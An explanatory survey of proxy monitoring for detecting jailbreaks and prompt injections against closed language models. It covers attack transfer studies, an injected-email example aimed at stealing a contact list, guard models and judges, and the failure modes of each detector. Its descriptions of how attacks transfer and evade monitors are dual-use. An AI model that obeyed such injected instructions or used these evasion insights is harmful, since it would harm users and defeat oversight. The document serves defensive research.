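# Proxy Models for Detecting Attacks on Closed AI Systems

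## Closed models, attacks on them, and what a proxy can show

Proxy monitoring is a method for detecting attacks on a large language model (LLM) whose internal workings the defender cannot inspect. The defender runs each incoming text through a second model, called the proxy, and raises an alarm if the proxy reacts the way a model under attack typically does. The model being defended is called the protected model. The proxy is usually a smaller model with public weights, which are the numbers a model acquires in training. A model is closed when its developer keeps its weights private and offers access only through a programming interface.

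The method works only to the extent that the proxy and the protected model react alike. Attacks often carry over from one model to another (attack transfer), but not always. Defenders have to establish case by case how well a measurement on the proxy predicts the same measurement on the protected model (surrogate fidelity). Most published tests use an open model as the protected one, which makes the experiment easier to run and check but differs from the intended use, where the protected model is closed. Any detection rate should be reported with which model the attackers targeted, which model the monitor read, and whether the attack succeeded on the protected model.

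### What a closed model reveals

A language model processes text in tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, for every token. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for each possible next token. Anyone who has the weights can read the hidden states and probabilities, and can also compute gradients, which measure how much the output would change if the input or the weights changed slightly.

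A customer of a closed model gets much less. At the lowest level of access, the interface returns only text. The next level adds log-probabilities. Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* defines a log-probability as the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to a token, so a token with probability 0.9 scores about −0.1 and one with probability 0.01 scores about −4.6. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an interface that returns one value for each token of the reply, plus the values of up to five likely alternatives at each position. These values cover the reply, not the prompt. They can show how narrowly a model refused, but they are available only once it has begun to answer, and the customer still gets no hidden states or gradients.

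Even this middle level is shrinking. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, lists log-probabilities among the parameters to remove unless reasoning effort (how much a model reasons before it answers) is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none", so developers get only text from them. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, but they may not return log-probabilities reliably. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users found that several GPT-5 models returned a value for the chosen token but gave a server error when asked for two or more alternatives.

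Google appears to have gone further by dropping log-probabilities from its Gemini 3.x models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why they were missing when Gemini 2.5 Flash returned them, and the reply was that this is intended. A forum reply is weaker evidence than documentation, but it is consistent with an error message that a user posted in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* Anthropic lets developers call its Claude models with OpenAI's software through a compatibility layer, but its *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page lists both log-probability fields as "Ignored". For xAI's models, the documentation of Pydantic, a third-party programming library, still lists settings that request log-probabilities, though this does not prove that every current model returns them. A defender who builds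 for the strongest commercial models should probably plan to receive only text.

### Defenders and the attacks they look for

The company that trained a model can read its hidden states. Most of those who can't are the company's customers and the firms that serve them. An application developer builds an email assistant or a help desk on another company's model. A security service filters prompts for many such applications. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, runs one for the country's public-service chatbots. An outside auditor may have to test a finished product with only an ordinary user's access.

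One kind of attack is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce content that its training should make it refuse. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) lists common ways to disguise the harmful request: inventing an emergency, using a fictional or academic frame, burying the request in computer code, and claiming to be an administrator. The disguised prompt normally still conveys the harmful goal, because the model has to recover that goal to act on it.

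In a prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in text that the model will process, hoping that they replace the task the model was given. Le and colleagues explain that this is possible because the developer's instructions, the user's message and any retrieved documents reach the model as a single stream of tokens with no adequate separation of privilege. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instructions into the chat box. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants them in a web page, document or email that an innocent user later asks the model to read. The instructions need not involve forbidden content, so a filter that searches for dangerous subject matter will let through a sentence like "Forward this message to the following address", which is harmless in itself.

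In system prompt leakage, an attacker tries to make the model repeat its system prompt, usually by direct injection. The prompt holds the developer's standing instructions, which may include business rules or other details the developer would rather keep private. Here too, the reply contains nothing a content filter would recognise as harmful.

Attempted attacks don't always succeed, and their success rates vary widely. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) cites one benchmark in which an agent built on GPT-4 followed injected instructions in roughly a quarter of cases, and another in which attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time against some models. An agent is a model that can call tools, for instance to send mail or query a database. A monitor that reports only that an injection is present doesn't show whether the attack succeeded.

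### One email through a proxy monitor

Suppose a user asks an assistant built on a closed model to summarise the day's mail. One message looks like an invoice, but a line near the end contains an instruction to send the user's contact list to a stranger. *PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also uses an email assistant as its example, and its detector shows the path such a message takes.

The application first separates the user's request from the email, because only the email comes from an untrusted source, and sends the email to the proxy. Zou and colleagues propose that when the protected model is closed, as GPT-4 is, a third-party service or the end user can run a smaller open model, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as the proxy. The proxy reads the email once and writes no reply. The monitor takes the hidden state of the last token at one layer and passes it to a probe, a small classifier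 that Zou and colleagues trained beforehand on clean texts and on texts with added instructions. The probe returns a score between 0 and 1, and the threshold is 0.5. If the email scores 0.93, the application withholds it from the closed model and perhaps warns the user. If it scores 0.08, the application forwards it to the closed model, which summarizes it.

Zou and colleagues report that, when reading Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the monitor missed 1.4% of injected texts on average and flagged 0.5% of clean ones. The labels record only whether a text contained an injection, not whether GPT-4 or any other protected model would have obeyed it. False alarms may also be more common on office mail, which is full of instructions from one person to another. Zou and colleagues start from the observation that clean data rarely contains instructions, and their clean test sets consist largely of question-answering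 material.

The proxy could supply signals other than a hidden state. The monitor could let the proxy answer the user's request and check this draft reply, which the user never sees, for signs that the proxy had started following the attacker's instructions. It could also give the proxy a decoy task, such as repeating a particular word after reading the email, and treat a missing word as evidence that the proxy had followed the email's instructions instead. Other internal signals include attention (the weight that a model puts on each earlier token), token probabilities and gradients. Attention, gradients and hidden states require a proxy with open weights, but some closed models return token probabilities for their replies. The defender could also use records of how the protected model answered past prompts to train the proxy to predict its next answer, and block the email if the proxy predicts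 that the protected model will comply with the attacker's instructions.

### Checks that use no proxy

A guard model is a separate classifier that labels a prompt, or a prompt with its reply, as safe or unsafe. An LLM judge does the same using a general-purpose model and written criteria. A proxy instead processes the text as the protected model would, and a monitor infers the attack from the text's effect on the proxy. The proxy must therefore resemble the protected model, unlike a guard model. The two approaches can overlap. The monitor of Zou and colleagues is trained on labelled attacks, as a guard model is, but it classifies a proxy's hidden states.

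Guard models tend to miss attacks that are unlike their training examples. The results of Meta's small Prompt Guard classifiers vary widely with the test. Prompt Guard missed 8.7% of the injections that Zou and colleagues assembled, but it also flagged 40.3% of clean texts. It caught 25 of the 159 attacks in the prompts from Singapore, which lean towards social engineering and fictional framing. The two teams used different attacks and may also have used different versions of Prompt Guard.

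For those same chatbots, Le and colleagues built their judge on Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a light, inexpensive model. It is instructed to strip away any fictional or academic frame, classify the request that remains, look for signs of a protective purpose, and argue against its draft verdict before giving a final one. It takes about 1.5 seconds per prompt, against about 4 seconds for GPT-5.1 in the same role. Pooling the verdicts of several judges helped slightly at best and often made results worse. A judge needs only the text and one extra model call, but it fails when the disguise works on it too, and it gives no evidence about how the protected model would respond.

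*DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tries to detect attacks by the way they are disguised. The system breaks a request into labelled blocks of content, rebuilds the request from those blocks alone, and compares the result with the original. Harmful content hidden in an odd structure tends to get lost in the blocks, which makes the rebuilt request weaker or vaguer. A second check judges the original wording directly, and the system blocks the request if either check fails. Yin and colleagues protected Qwen2.5-72B, an open model that they treated as closed, and counted an attack as successful only when the final reply was harmful. Averaged over nine sets of attacks, the success rate fell from 23.7% to 3.3%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.1% to 1.9%. The system was much less effective against role-play prompts of the "Do Anything Now" type, whose success rate fell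 from 42.8% to 24.9%. The method needs several extra model calls for each request. It also doesn't cover injection through retrieved documents and tools, so its protection against the invoice is untested.

Other checks wait for the protected model to act. An output filter can see what the model wrote, but it needs a finished reply and misses harm that an agent has already done through a tool. DriftNet, a detector by Pinjari and Saint-Germain, reads the log of an agent's tool calls and marks the step where an injection entered, the steps that served the attacker, and any injection that the agent resisted. It needs no access to the model, so it can work on closed agents. On its test set, it found the exact point of entry in 98.7% of attacked runs and raised no alarm on 218 resisted attacks. However, the runs are synthetic and come from a single generator, and Pinjari and Saint-Germain acknowledge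 that a simple lookup of the names and addresses in them reaches 86% accuracy. DriftNet also cannot stop an action before it happens, so data may already be gone by the time it flags an attack.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Le and colleagues use a judge that gives each prompt one of six scores from 0 to 1, based on its verdict and stated confidence, and flags any prompt that scores above 0.5. Their test set contained 159 attacks and 770 harmless prompts. The published rates imply the following counts.

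| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 138 | 21 | 159 |
| Harmless prompts | 30 | 740 | 770 |

The detection rate is the share of attacks that a monitor flags, here 138 of 159, or 86.8%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, here 30 of 770, or 3.9%. Neither rate depends on how common attacks are, but the share of alarms that are correct does. If 100 out of 100,000 incoming prompts were attacks, the same two rates would produce about 87 correct alarms and nearly 3,900 false ones. Ordinary traffic might set off fewer false alarms, because Le and colleagues deliberately included harmless prompts that resemble attacks. Even so, a low false-positive rate can produce more alarms than people have time to read.

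The threshold is the score above which the monitor flags an input, and moving it trades the detection rate against the false alarm rate. If three attacks score 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4, and three harmless texts score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.0, a threshold of 0.5 catches two attacks and raises one false alarm. Lowering it to 0.3 catches the third attack but keeps the false alarm. Raising it to 0.7 instead removes the false alarm and still catches the first two attacks.

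AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores separate attacks from harmless inputs without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, with ties counting as half. The example has nine such pairs, and the attack scores higher in eight of them, which gives an AUROC of 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A defender still has to run the monitor at one threshold, usually one with very few false alarms, and the detection rate there can be poor even when the AUROC is high.

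All these measures depend on what the tester counted as an attack. If the tester counted any text that contains an injection, an alarm on an injected email that the protected model would have ignored still counts as a hit. If the tester counted only text that took over the proxy, an email that takes over only the protected model isn't counted as an attack, so the monitor can get a perfect score while missing every such email.

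## When an attack on one model also works on another

A monitor that waits for the proxy to misbehave can catch an attack only if the attack works on the proxy too. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, define this carry-over, attack transfer, formally. Let f₁ be the model for which an attacker wrote the prompt p, let f₂ be another model, and let c be a test that is true when a reply is harmful. A safety classifier or a human reader can apply the test. The prompt transfers if both replies meet it:

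p transfers from f₁ to f₂ ⟺ c(f₁(p)) and c(f₂(p))

For a prompt injection, the test would be whether the model followed the planted instruction.

Measured transfer rates depend heavily on the test. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that weak judges overstate transfer because they often count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, even when it contains nothing harmful. Chance also affects the results, because a model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. When Angell and colleagues drew ten replies to each prompt and scored them for harm from 0 to 1, nearly one prompt in five produced both a 0 and a 1. A study that draws a single reply from each model will therefore record some failures of transfer that are due to chance.

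### Why direction matters

The transfer rate is the share of attacks that work on one model that also work on a second, so it depends on which model comes first. Suppose 100 attacks in a collection work on a large model, 400 work on a small one, and 80 work on both. The transfer rate is 20% (80 out of 400) from the small model to the large one, and 80% (80 out of 100) from the large model to the small one.

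Attackers usually develop a prompt on a small open model, where they can compute gradients, and then try it on a larger closed one. A proxy monitor depends on how often attacks transfer the other way, from large to small, because it can detect an attack on the protected model only if that attack also affects the proxy.

The best-known figures measure how often attacks built on open models work on closed ones, which is the direction attackers use. Cai and colleagues cite prompts that an automated method called GCG produced against two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco. These prompts worked more than 45% of the time on GPT-4 and Claude 1, and more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) gives a more modest result from the same 2023 work, that prompts built on Vicuna alone raised a harmfulness score by around 24% on a similar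 group of closed models. All these models are several generations old, and the figures don't show how many attacks on GPT-4 would have worked on Vicuna. Cai and colleagues measured transfer in this reverse direction, from three large open models to six small ones, and found that the rates varied.

### Explanations from image classifiers

Researchers studied transfer in image classifiers long before they studied it in chatbots. An adversarial example is an input with a small change that makes a classifier give a wrong answer. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot and colleagues measured how well such examples transferred between every pair of several machine-learning techniques, and also attacked commercial classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) lists decision trees, logistic regression and neural networks among the techniques,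 and reports that examples transferred between models with different parameters, training data and even techniques. A decision tree and a neural network reach their answers in very different ways, so a shared design cannot fully explain transfer.

One possible cause is that the models have similar decision boundaries. A decision boundary is the border, in the space of possible inputs, where a classifier's answer changes. A small change that pushes an image across one model's boundary will then probably push it across the other's.

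Another explanation concerns the training data. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes a proposal by Ilyas and colleagues that models learn "non-robust features", patterns that help predict the right label but that a small change can alter. Models of any design can learn the same patterns from similar data, so an attacker who alters those patterns can fool them all. Shared training data would then make transfer more likely, although attacks also transfer between models trained on different datasets. The survey *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes the causes of transfer as poorly understood and notes experiments in which attacks did not always transfer.

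The 2020 survey also reports that Liu and colleagues found that attacks meant to cause any wrong label transferred easily to a second model, while attacks meant to cause a particular wrong label rarely produced that label there. If language models behave similarly, the email with the hidden instruction might make the proxy behave abnormally without making it send out the contact list. A monitor that looks for any abnormal behaviour would then catch more attacks than one that looks only for the attacker's intended result.

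### Similar hidden states

Whether an attack transfers between language models may depend on how similar their hidden states are. Angell and colleagues tested 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and used GPT-4o-mini to score the replies. They measured a jailbreak's strength on one model by its average score over ten replies, and counted it as successful on another model if at least one of ten replies scored 0.5 or higher.

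They measured similarity on 10,000 harmless prompts, so that refusals would not affect the comparison. For each prompt, they took the hidden state of the last token about four-fifths of the way through the model's layers and found the 100 other prompts with the closest hidden states. If G and G′ are the sets of prompt-and-neighbour pairs found in the two models, then

similarity = |G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|

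If the two models' lists have 50 of their 100 neighbours in common, the lists together contain 150 different prompts, so the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33.

For each of the 380 ordered pairs of models, Angell and colleagues then computed an AUROC for how well an attack's strength on the first model predicted its success on the second. No highly similar pair had a low AUROC, but some dissimilar pairs had a high one. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. However, they averaged the two directions for each pair, so the averages don't show the large-to-small result that a defender needs. A closed model's customer also can't compute this similarity, because it requires the hidden states of both models.

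Angell and colleagues tested whether similarity causes transfer by making pairs of open models more similar. They trained one model, the student, to imitate the answers of another, the teacher, to 52,000 harmless instructions, and mixed in the student's own refusals so that it would keep its safety training. With Gemma-2 27B as the teacher and Qwen-2.5 14B as the student, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 common neighbours in 100 to about 59. In two other pairs it rose by 0.10 to 0.12. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the student then succeeded more often on the teacher. The version published the next year, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026), presents transfer as a consequence of similar representations.

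The experiment supports that interpretation but doesn't fully isolate the effect of similarity, since imitation may also change a student's style and how readily it answers. It measured transfer from student to teacher, which is the direction attackers need. A defender could train a proxy on a closed model's harmless replies in the same way, but would have to check separately whether attacks on the closed model can be detected on the proxy.

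*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses 10,000 attack strings per model, each added to the end of a request. The strings that transferred to other models were mainly those that pushed a model's hidden state strongly away from the direction associated with refusal. Shifts in other directions mattered less, and their effect varied from model to model.

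### Shared data and shared ancestry

Shared training data only weakly predicts which jailbreaks two language models have in common. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared models trained on 25 collections of text. For each collection, they took three one-billion-parameter models from separate runs of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text. The three runs differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. They then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy, to produce 150 models. Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

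They compared how often each prompt avoided a refusal on the two models in a pair. They called a jailbreak reliable on a model if it avoided a refusal at least 90% of the time, and counted how many jailbreaks that were reliable on one model were also reliable on the other.

| What the two models share | Correlation of success rates | Reliable jailbreaks that carry over |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
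| The same data, but different runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither data nor run | 0.779 | 58.7% |

A new run causes most of the loss, and also changing the data adds little. Repeating a run with the same data and seed on different hardware raised the correlation only to 0.844. The realistic maximum for carry-over in this test is 75%, because even two near copies often fall on different sides of the nine-in-ten threshold.

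Strong jailbreaks transferred better than these percentages suggest. The tenth of prompts that worked best on one model succeeded about 93% as often on another model trained separately on the same data. The training data strongly affected how often jailbreaks succeeded overall, but had little effect on which prompts worked.

These rates are probably higher than a real proxy would achieve. All 150 models had the same architecture, size and safety training, whereas a proxy and a commercial model usually differ in all three. Chang and colleagues also counted any response that wasn't a refusal as a success, and their automatic judge missed many refusals. The judge put the average success rate at 53%, but an audit of its labels lowered that to 28%. Under human labels, four of the models still agreed more closely within a run than between runs. It is not known whether the pattern holds for models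 with far more than one billion parameters.

A defender would therefore gain most from a proxy that comes from the protected model's own pretraining run. This is possible when a company fine-tunes an open model (trains it further for its own purpose) and keeps the result private. *One Leak Away* (2025) describes probes that used the hidden states of Llama2-7b-chat to predict whether a jailbreak would transfer to a fine-tuned version not used to train the probes. From about the fifteenth layer onward, the probes were right about 75% of the time or more. How useful that accuracy is depends on how many of the prompts transferred. If three-quarters did, a monitor that always predicted transfer would be right 75% of the time.

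### Image jailbreaks that fail to transfer

A vision-language model (VLM) accepts images as well as text. A vision component turns the image into vectors, and a connecting network converts these into a form that the language model can process. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues tested more than 40 open VLMs with images designed to make a model answer harmful requests. Every image worked on the model it was made for but had little or no effect on other models, even when the two models used the same vision component or the same language model. Designing one image to work on eight VLMs at once didn't help it work on any others.

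The exceptions were near copies. Schaeffer and colleagues tested four VLMs that started from identical weights and differed only in how much additional data they were trained on. An image made for one raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the original target. Transfer was weaker after further training. An image made for a VLM after one pass through its training data produced a score of about 40% on the same VLM after three passes, not far above the 30% without an attack. Images made for eight near copies together usually worked almost perfectly on another near copy, but they failed on a VLM trained in two stages instead of one. Schaeffer and colleagues largely failed to find transferable image attacks, but they do not claim that such attacks are impossible.

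Gupta and colleagues later proposed an explanation and illustrated it with two simple models. The first turns an input x into a representation φ(x) and outputs w·φ(x), where w is a fixed list of weights. The second uses a rotated representation, Q⁻¹φ(x), and the weights Qᵀw. The two outputs are always equal, so any change to the input affects both equally. But adding the same vector δ directly to each representation shifts the first output by w·δ and the second by w·Qδ, which usually differ.

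If the rotation is random and δ is the most damaging change for the first model, the average size of its effect on the second model is about √(2/(πH)) times the size of its effect on the first, where H is the length of the representation. For H = 4,096, the length of a hidden state in Llama 3 8B, this ratio is about 1.2%. The change is as likely to help the second model as to harm it.

Gupta and colleagues argue that an image attack on a VLM resembles a change to the representation. Their later conference abstract, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, traces this to the connecting network, which differs from model to model, whereas text enters through a shared set of tokens. To test this, they made text attacks for pairs of VLMs from a suite that Schaeffer and colleagues had also used, and tried each attack on 14 other VLMs. Success ranged from 0% to 100%, and there was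 some sign that attacks transferred better between VLMs with the same language model. Image attacks also transferred when the connecting networks produced closely aligned representations. The results fit the explanation, but the range for text shows that a shared form of input doesn't guarantee transfer.

Under the similarity measure of Angell and colleagues, the two simple models would count as identical, because rotation leaves the distances between hidden states unchanged. Yet an attack on one model's representation hardly affects the other model. A proxy that works well against text attacks may therefore miss nearly every image attack, so a defender has to test it on text and image attacks separately.

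### Detection by disagreement

A failure to transfer can also expose an attack. *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) is based on a software technique introduced in 1977. Developers independently write several programs to the same specification, and the system runs them together and compares their results. Independent programs are unlikely to have the same flaw, so different results point to an error. Flight-control software on modern airliners uses this method.

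Speech recognisers can check each other in the same way. An attacker might alter a recording so that it still sounds like "play some music" to a person, but one recogniser transcribes it as "open the front door". If the other recognisers still produce "play some music", the mismatch reveals the attack. This check relies on the attack failing on the other recognisers, whereas a monitor that flags an attack when the proxy misbehaves needs the attack to work on the proxy too.

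| | Attack works only on the protected model | Attack works on both models |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy monitor | Misses the attack | Raises an alarm |
| Disagreement detector | Raises an alarm | Misses the attack |

The result in the lower right cell depends on both models producing the same wrong output. If image attacks are a guide, that should be uncommon when the attacker wants one exact result, and a recording that only garbles the second recogniser's transcript would still cause a disagreement. The choice of second model also differs, because a proxy should be as closely related to the protected model as possible, while a disagreement detector benefits from one built independently by another team.

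Disagreement is easier to interpret in speech recognition than in chat, because a clear recording has one correct transcript while a question may have many good answers. Two chatbots will therefore differ in wording even without an attack. A detector could compare only whether each model refused, but models also differ in which harmless requests they refuse, and each difference would cause a false alarm. Like an output filter, a disagreement detector has to wait for the protected model's reply.

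## Inspecting a small model's draft replies

In May 2026, Cai and colleagues presented a safeguard that uses a proxy's draft replies to detect jailbreaks. When a prompt arrives, a very small model acts as the proxy and writes several drafts. A guard model reads the prompt together with each draft and labels the pair safe or unsafe. If it labels too many pairs unsafe, the safeguard refuses the request and the protected model never receives it.

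The design is a compromise between two common ways of using a guard model. A guard that reads only the prompt is fast, but it often misses attacks whose purpose becomes clear only in the reply. Llama Guard 2, Meta's eight-billion-parameter guard, caught 71.6% of one set of jailbreaks against Llama-3-70B from the prompts alone. A guard that also reads the protected model's reply has more evidence, but the defender pays for that reply even when the guard blocks it. A small model's draft gives the guard a reply to read at a small fraction of that cost.

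The idea comes from speculative decoding, which speeds up a large model by having a small model propose the next few tokens for the large model to accept or reject. Cai and colleagues instead use complete drafts, and only to judge the prompt. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025) stays closer to the original technique. It combines two models while they generate the reply, and measures jailbreak risk by how often their tokens agree. Customers of a closed model cannot use such a defence, because it has to intervene in the large model's choice of each token.

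### How often attacks carried over to small models

Cai and colleagues measured transfer with 50 harmful requests on subjects such as hacking, fraud and violence. Three automated attack generators (GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR) turned the requests into jailbreaks for three protected models (Llama-3-70B, Qwen1.5-72B and Phi-3-medium). This produced about 30,000 prompts, but the test covered fewer distinct attacks than that, because Cai and colleagues let GCG and AutoDAN continue after a success and kept the prompts from every iteration. Each of the 450 combinations of request, generator and model contributed about 67 prompts on average, many of them versions of the same attack.

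The six small models had between 125 million and one billion parameters: OPT-125M, SmolLM-135M, SmolLM2-135M, SmolLM2-360M, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. Cai and colleagues defined the transfer rate from a protected model to a small one as

TR = (1/N) Σᵢ [(1/b) Σⱼ Lᵢ Sᵢⱼ]

where N is the number of harmful requests and b is the number of drafts per prompt. Lᵢ is 1 if the guard labels the protected model's reply to attack i unsafe, and 0 otherwise. Sᵢⱼ is the corresponding label for the small model's draft number j.

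The formula divides by all the requests, including those for which the attack failed on the protected model. Suppose half of the attacks work on the protected model, and half of the drafts for those attacks are unsafe. The formula gives 0.25, although half of the successful attacks carried over. In an appendix, Cai and colleagues describe their results as the share of successful attacks that carried over, so it is unclear which quantity they computed. If they followed the formula, a low rate may simply mean that the attack often failed on the protected model.

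With one draft per prompt, GCG's final prompts had transfer rates of up to 0.88. The highest rates were for attacks on Phi-3-medium and Llama-3-70B that Cai and colleagues tried on OPT-125M and SmolLM-135M. AutoDAN's highest rate was 0.53, and most of its rates were below 0.2. Its attacks on Phi-3-medium hardly transferred.

This comparison left out PAIR, which is probably the most relevant of the three generators for a closed model. GCG and AutoDAN adjust a prompt to raise the probability that the protected model assigns to a harmful answer, so they need more than the model's text. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) lists GCG as needing full access to the model and PAIR as needing only its replies. An attacker could build GCG prompts on an open model and try them on a closed one, but Cai and colleagues tested prompts made directly for the protected model.

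Transfer also depended on the subject of the request and on the protected model. Transfer rates for hacking, violence, theft and misinformation often exceeded 0.6 on the four more susceptible small models, while rates for cyberbullying, illegal drugs and fraud were generally lower. Violent requests that worked on Llama-3-70B and Phi-3-medium had transfer rates of 0.70 to 0.90 on OPT-125M and SmolLM-135M, but rates for similar attacks on Qwen1.5-72B were often below 0.20. These comparisons rest on few cases, since only two of the 50 requests concern illegal drugs. Even so, a defender can't assume that one detection rate applies to every kind of harm or every protected model.

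SmolLM2-135M reacted to far fewer attacks than SmolLM-135M, although the two models are the same size. A proxy's usefulness therefore depends on more than its size, and a defender may do better with an older or less carefully trained model than with a newer one.

### What an unsafe draft means

A high transfer rate does not necessarily mean that the attack worked on the small model. GCG's transfer rates were high throughout its search and did not rise consistently as it refined its prompts. GCG adds a string to the end of a request but leaves the request readable, so the small models may have been answering the plain request, with the string making little difference. Testing the same requests without the attack would help separate the effect of the string from that of the request.

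The small model would still be useful as an alarm if it answered harmful requests that the protected model would refuse. The safeguard would block some attacks that would have failed anyway, and the user would get a refusal either way. But the alarm would then show mainly that the request is harmful, not that the protected model is vulnerable to it.

The guard may also label a draft unsafe when it contains nothing useful to an attacker. In one example of a transferred jailbreak from Cai and colleagues, the prompt begins with a request for a bot that automates hate speech, and OPT-125M's draft rambles about an enormous bot that would try to kill the writer. In *HarmMetric Eval*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested how well guards and judges separate harmful replies from replies that are irrelevant, merely repeat the prompt, or agree to help and then stop. They found that guards tend to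 overrate the harmfulness of all three kinds of harmless reply, probably because guards are rarely trained to consider whether a reply is relevant or useful. A model with 125 million parameters is likely to produce many such replies.

Yang and colleagues tested Llama Guard and Llama Guard 4, so the finding may not hold equally for Llama Guard 2. If it does, the measured transfer rates overstate how often the small models gave harmful help. The effect on detection is less clear, because an alarm on a harmful prompt is correct even if the draft is nonsense. The guard reads the prompt alongside every draft, so some of its unsafe labels may come mainly from the prompt. A useful control would pair each prompt with the same meaningless reply and count how many attacks the guard still flags.

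### How many drafts must be unsafe

Let ℓⱼ be 1 if the guard labels draft j unsafe, and 0 otherwise. The safeguard blocks the prompt if

(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_b) / b > τ

where τ is the threshold. Cai and colleagues also count a refusal by the draft model as a sign of a harmful prompt, but they do not explain how refusals enter this formula.

Their main detection tests used 20 drafts and a threshold of 0.15. Three unsafe drafts out of 20 make exactly 0.15, which doesn't exceed the threshold, so the safeguard needs four. If the drafts were independent and each had the same probability q of being unsafe, the chance of an alarm would be

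P(alarm) = 1 − Σₖ₌₀³ C(20, k) qᵏ (1 − q)²⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k drafts from 20. The table compares this rule with one that blocks the prompt after a single unsafe draft. Its last column assumes that the 20 drafts consist of four independent replies, each repeated five times.

| Chance that a draft is unsafe | Alarm at one unsafe draft, independent drafts | Alarm at four unsafe drafts, independent drafts | Alarm at four unsafe drafts, four replies repeated five times |
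|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | under 0.01% | 4% |
| 10% | 88% | 13% | 34% |
| 20% | 99% | 59% | 59% |
| 30% | 99.9% | 89% | 76% |

Cai and colleagues argue that any unsafe draft strongly indicates malicious intent, because harmless prompts in their tests almost never produced one. They suggest, for example, that one unsafe draft in 20 could be a warning. But their own setting would let that prompt through, along with most attacks that make one draft in ten unsafe. Such attacks are common if AutoDAN's low transfer rates are typical.

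The sensitivity appendix explains why the paper does not use the stricter rule, which blocks a prompt if a single draft is unsafe. Under that rule, generating more drafts reduced missed attacks but blocked more harmless prompts. So harmless prompts occasionally produce a draft labelled unsafe, and with enough drafts one is likely to appear. Raising the threshold reduced these false alarms but let more attacks through. Above a threshold of about 0.5, the share of missed attacks levelled off, so few of the attacks still detected had only a narrow majority of unsafe drafts.

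The calculation for independent drafts is only a rough guide, because Cai and colleagues generated their drafts with beam search, which often produces replies that share most of their wording. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of text generation methods, explains that beam search keeps a fixed number of the most likely partial replies at each step and extends them. *Diverse Beam Search* (2016) criticises the method for the similarity of its outputs, and *Determinantal Beam Search* (2021) also notes this overlap. Cai and colleagues combined beam search with top-p sampling, which picks each token at random from the most probable candidates, to make the drafts more varied. They do not report how different the drafts were.

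Repetition makes the safeguard more likely to catch a weak attack and less likely to catch a strong one, as the table's last column shows. It also makes false alarms much more likely. A harmless prompt with a 1% chance of an unsafe draft almost never triggers an alarm when the drafts are independent, but it triggers one 4% of the time when each reply appears five times, because a single unsafe reply then produces five unsafe labels.

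Changing the number of drafts from 5 to 35 made little difference to the share of missed attacks, except under the rule that needs only one unsafe draft. The extra drafts caught more attacks under that rule, so they were not all copies. The small difference under the other rules could mean that many were near copies, but independent drafts could give a similar average. At a threshold of 0.15, going from 5 to 35 independent drafts would raise detection from 83% to 97% for an attack that makes 30% of drafts unsafe, and lower it from 41% to 13% for an attack that makes 10% unsafe. These changes could cancel out over a mixed set of attacks. A defender might get similar results from five or ten drafts with less computation.

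### Missed attacks

Cai and colleagues tested the safeguard with two draft models, OPT-125M and SmolLM-135M. They compared it with Llama Guard 2 in its two usual roles, reading only the prompt and reading both the prompt and the protected model's reply. The same version of Llama Guard 2 labeled the drafts, so any improvement should come from the drafts rather than a better guard. With OPT-125M, the safeguard reduced missed attacks by an average of 32.37% compared with the prompt-only guard and 17.38% compared with the guard that also read the reply. With SmolLM-135M, the reductions were 28.96% and 13.88%.

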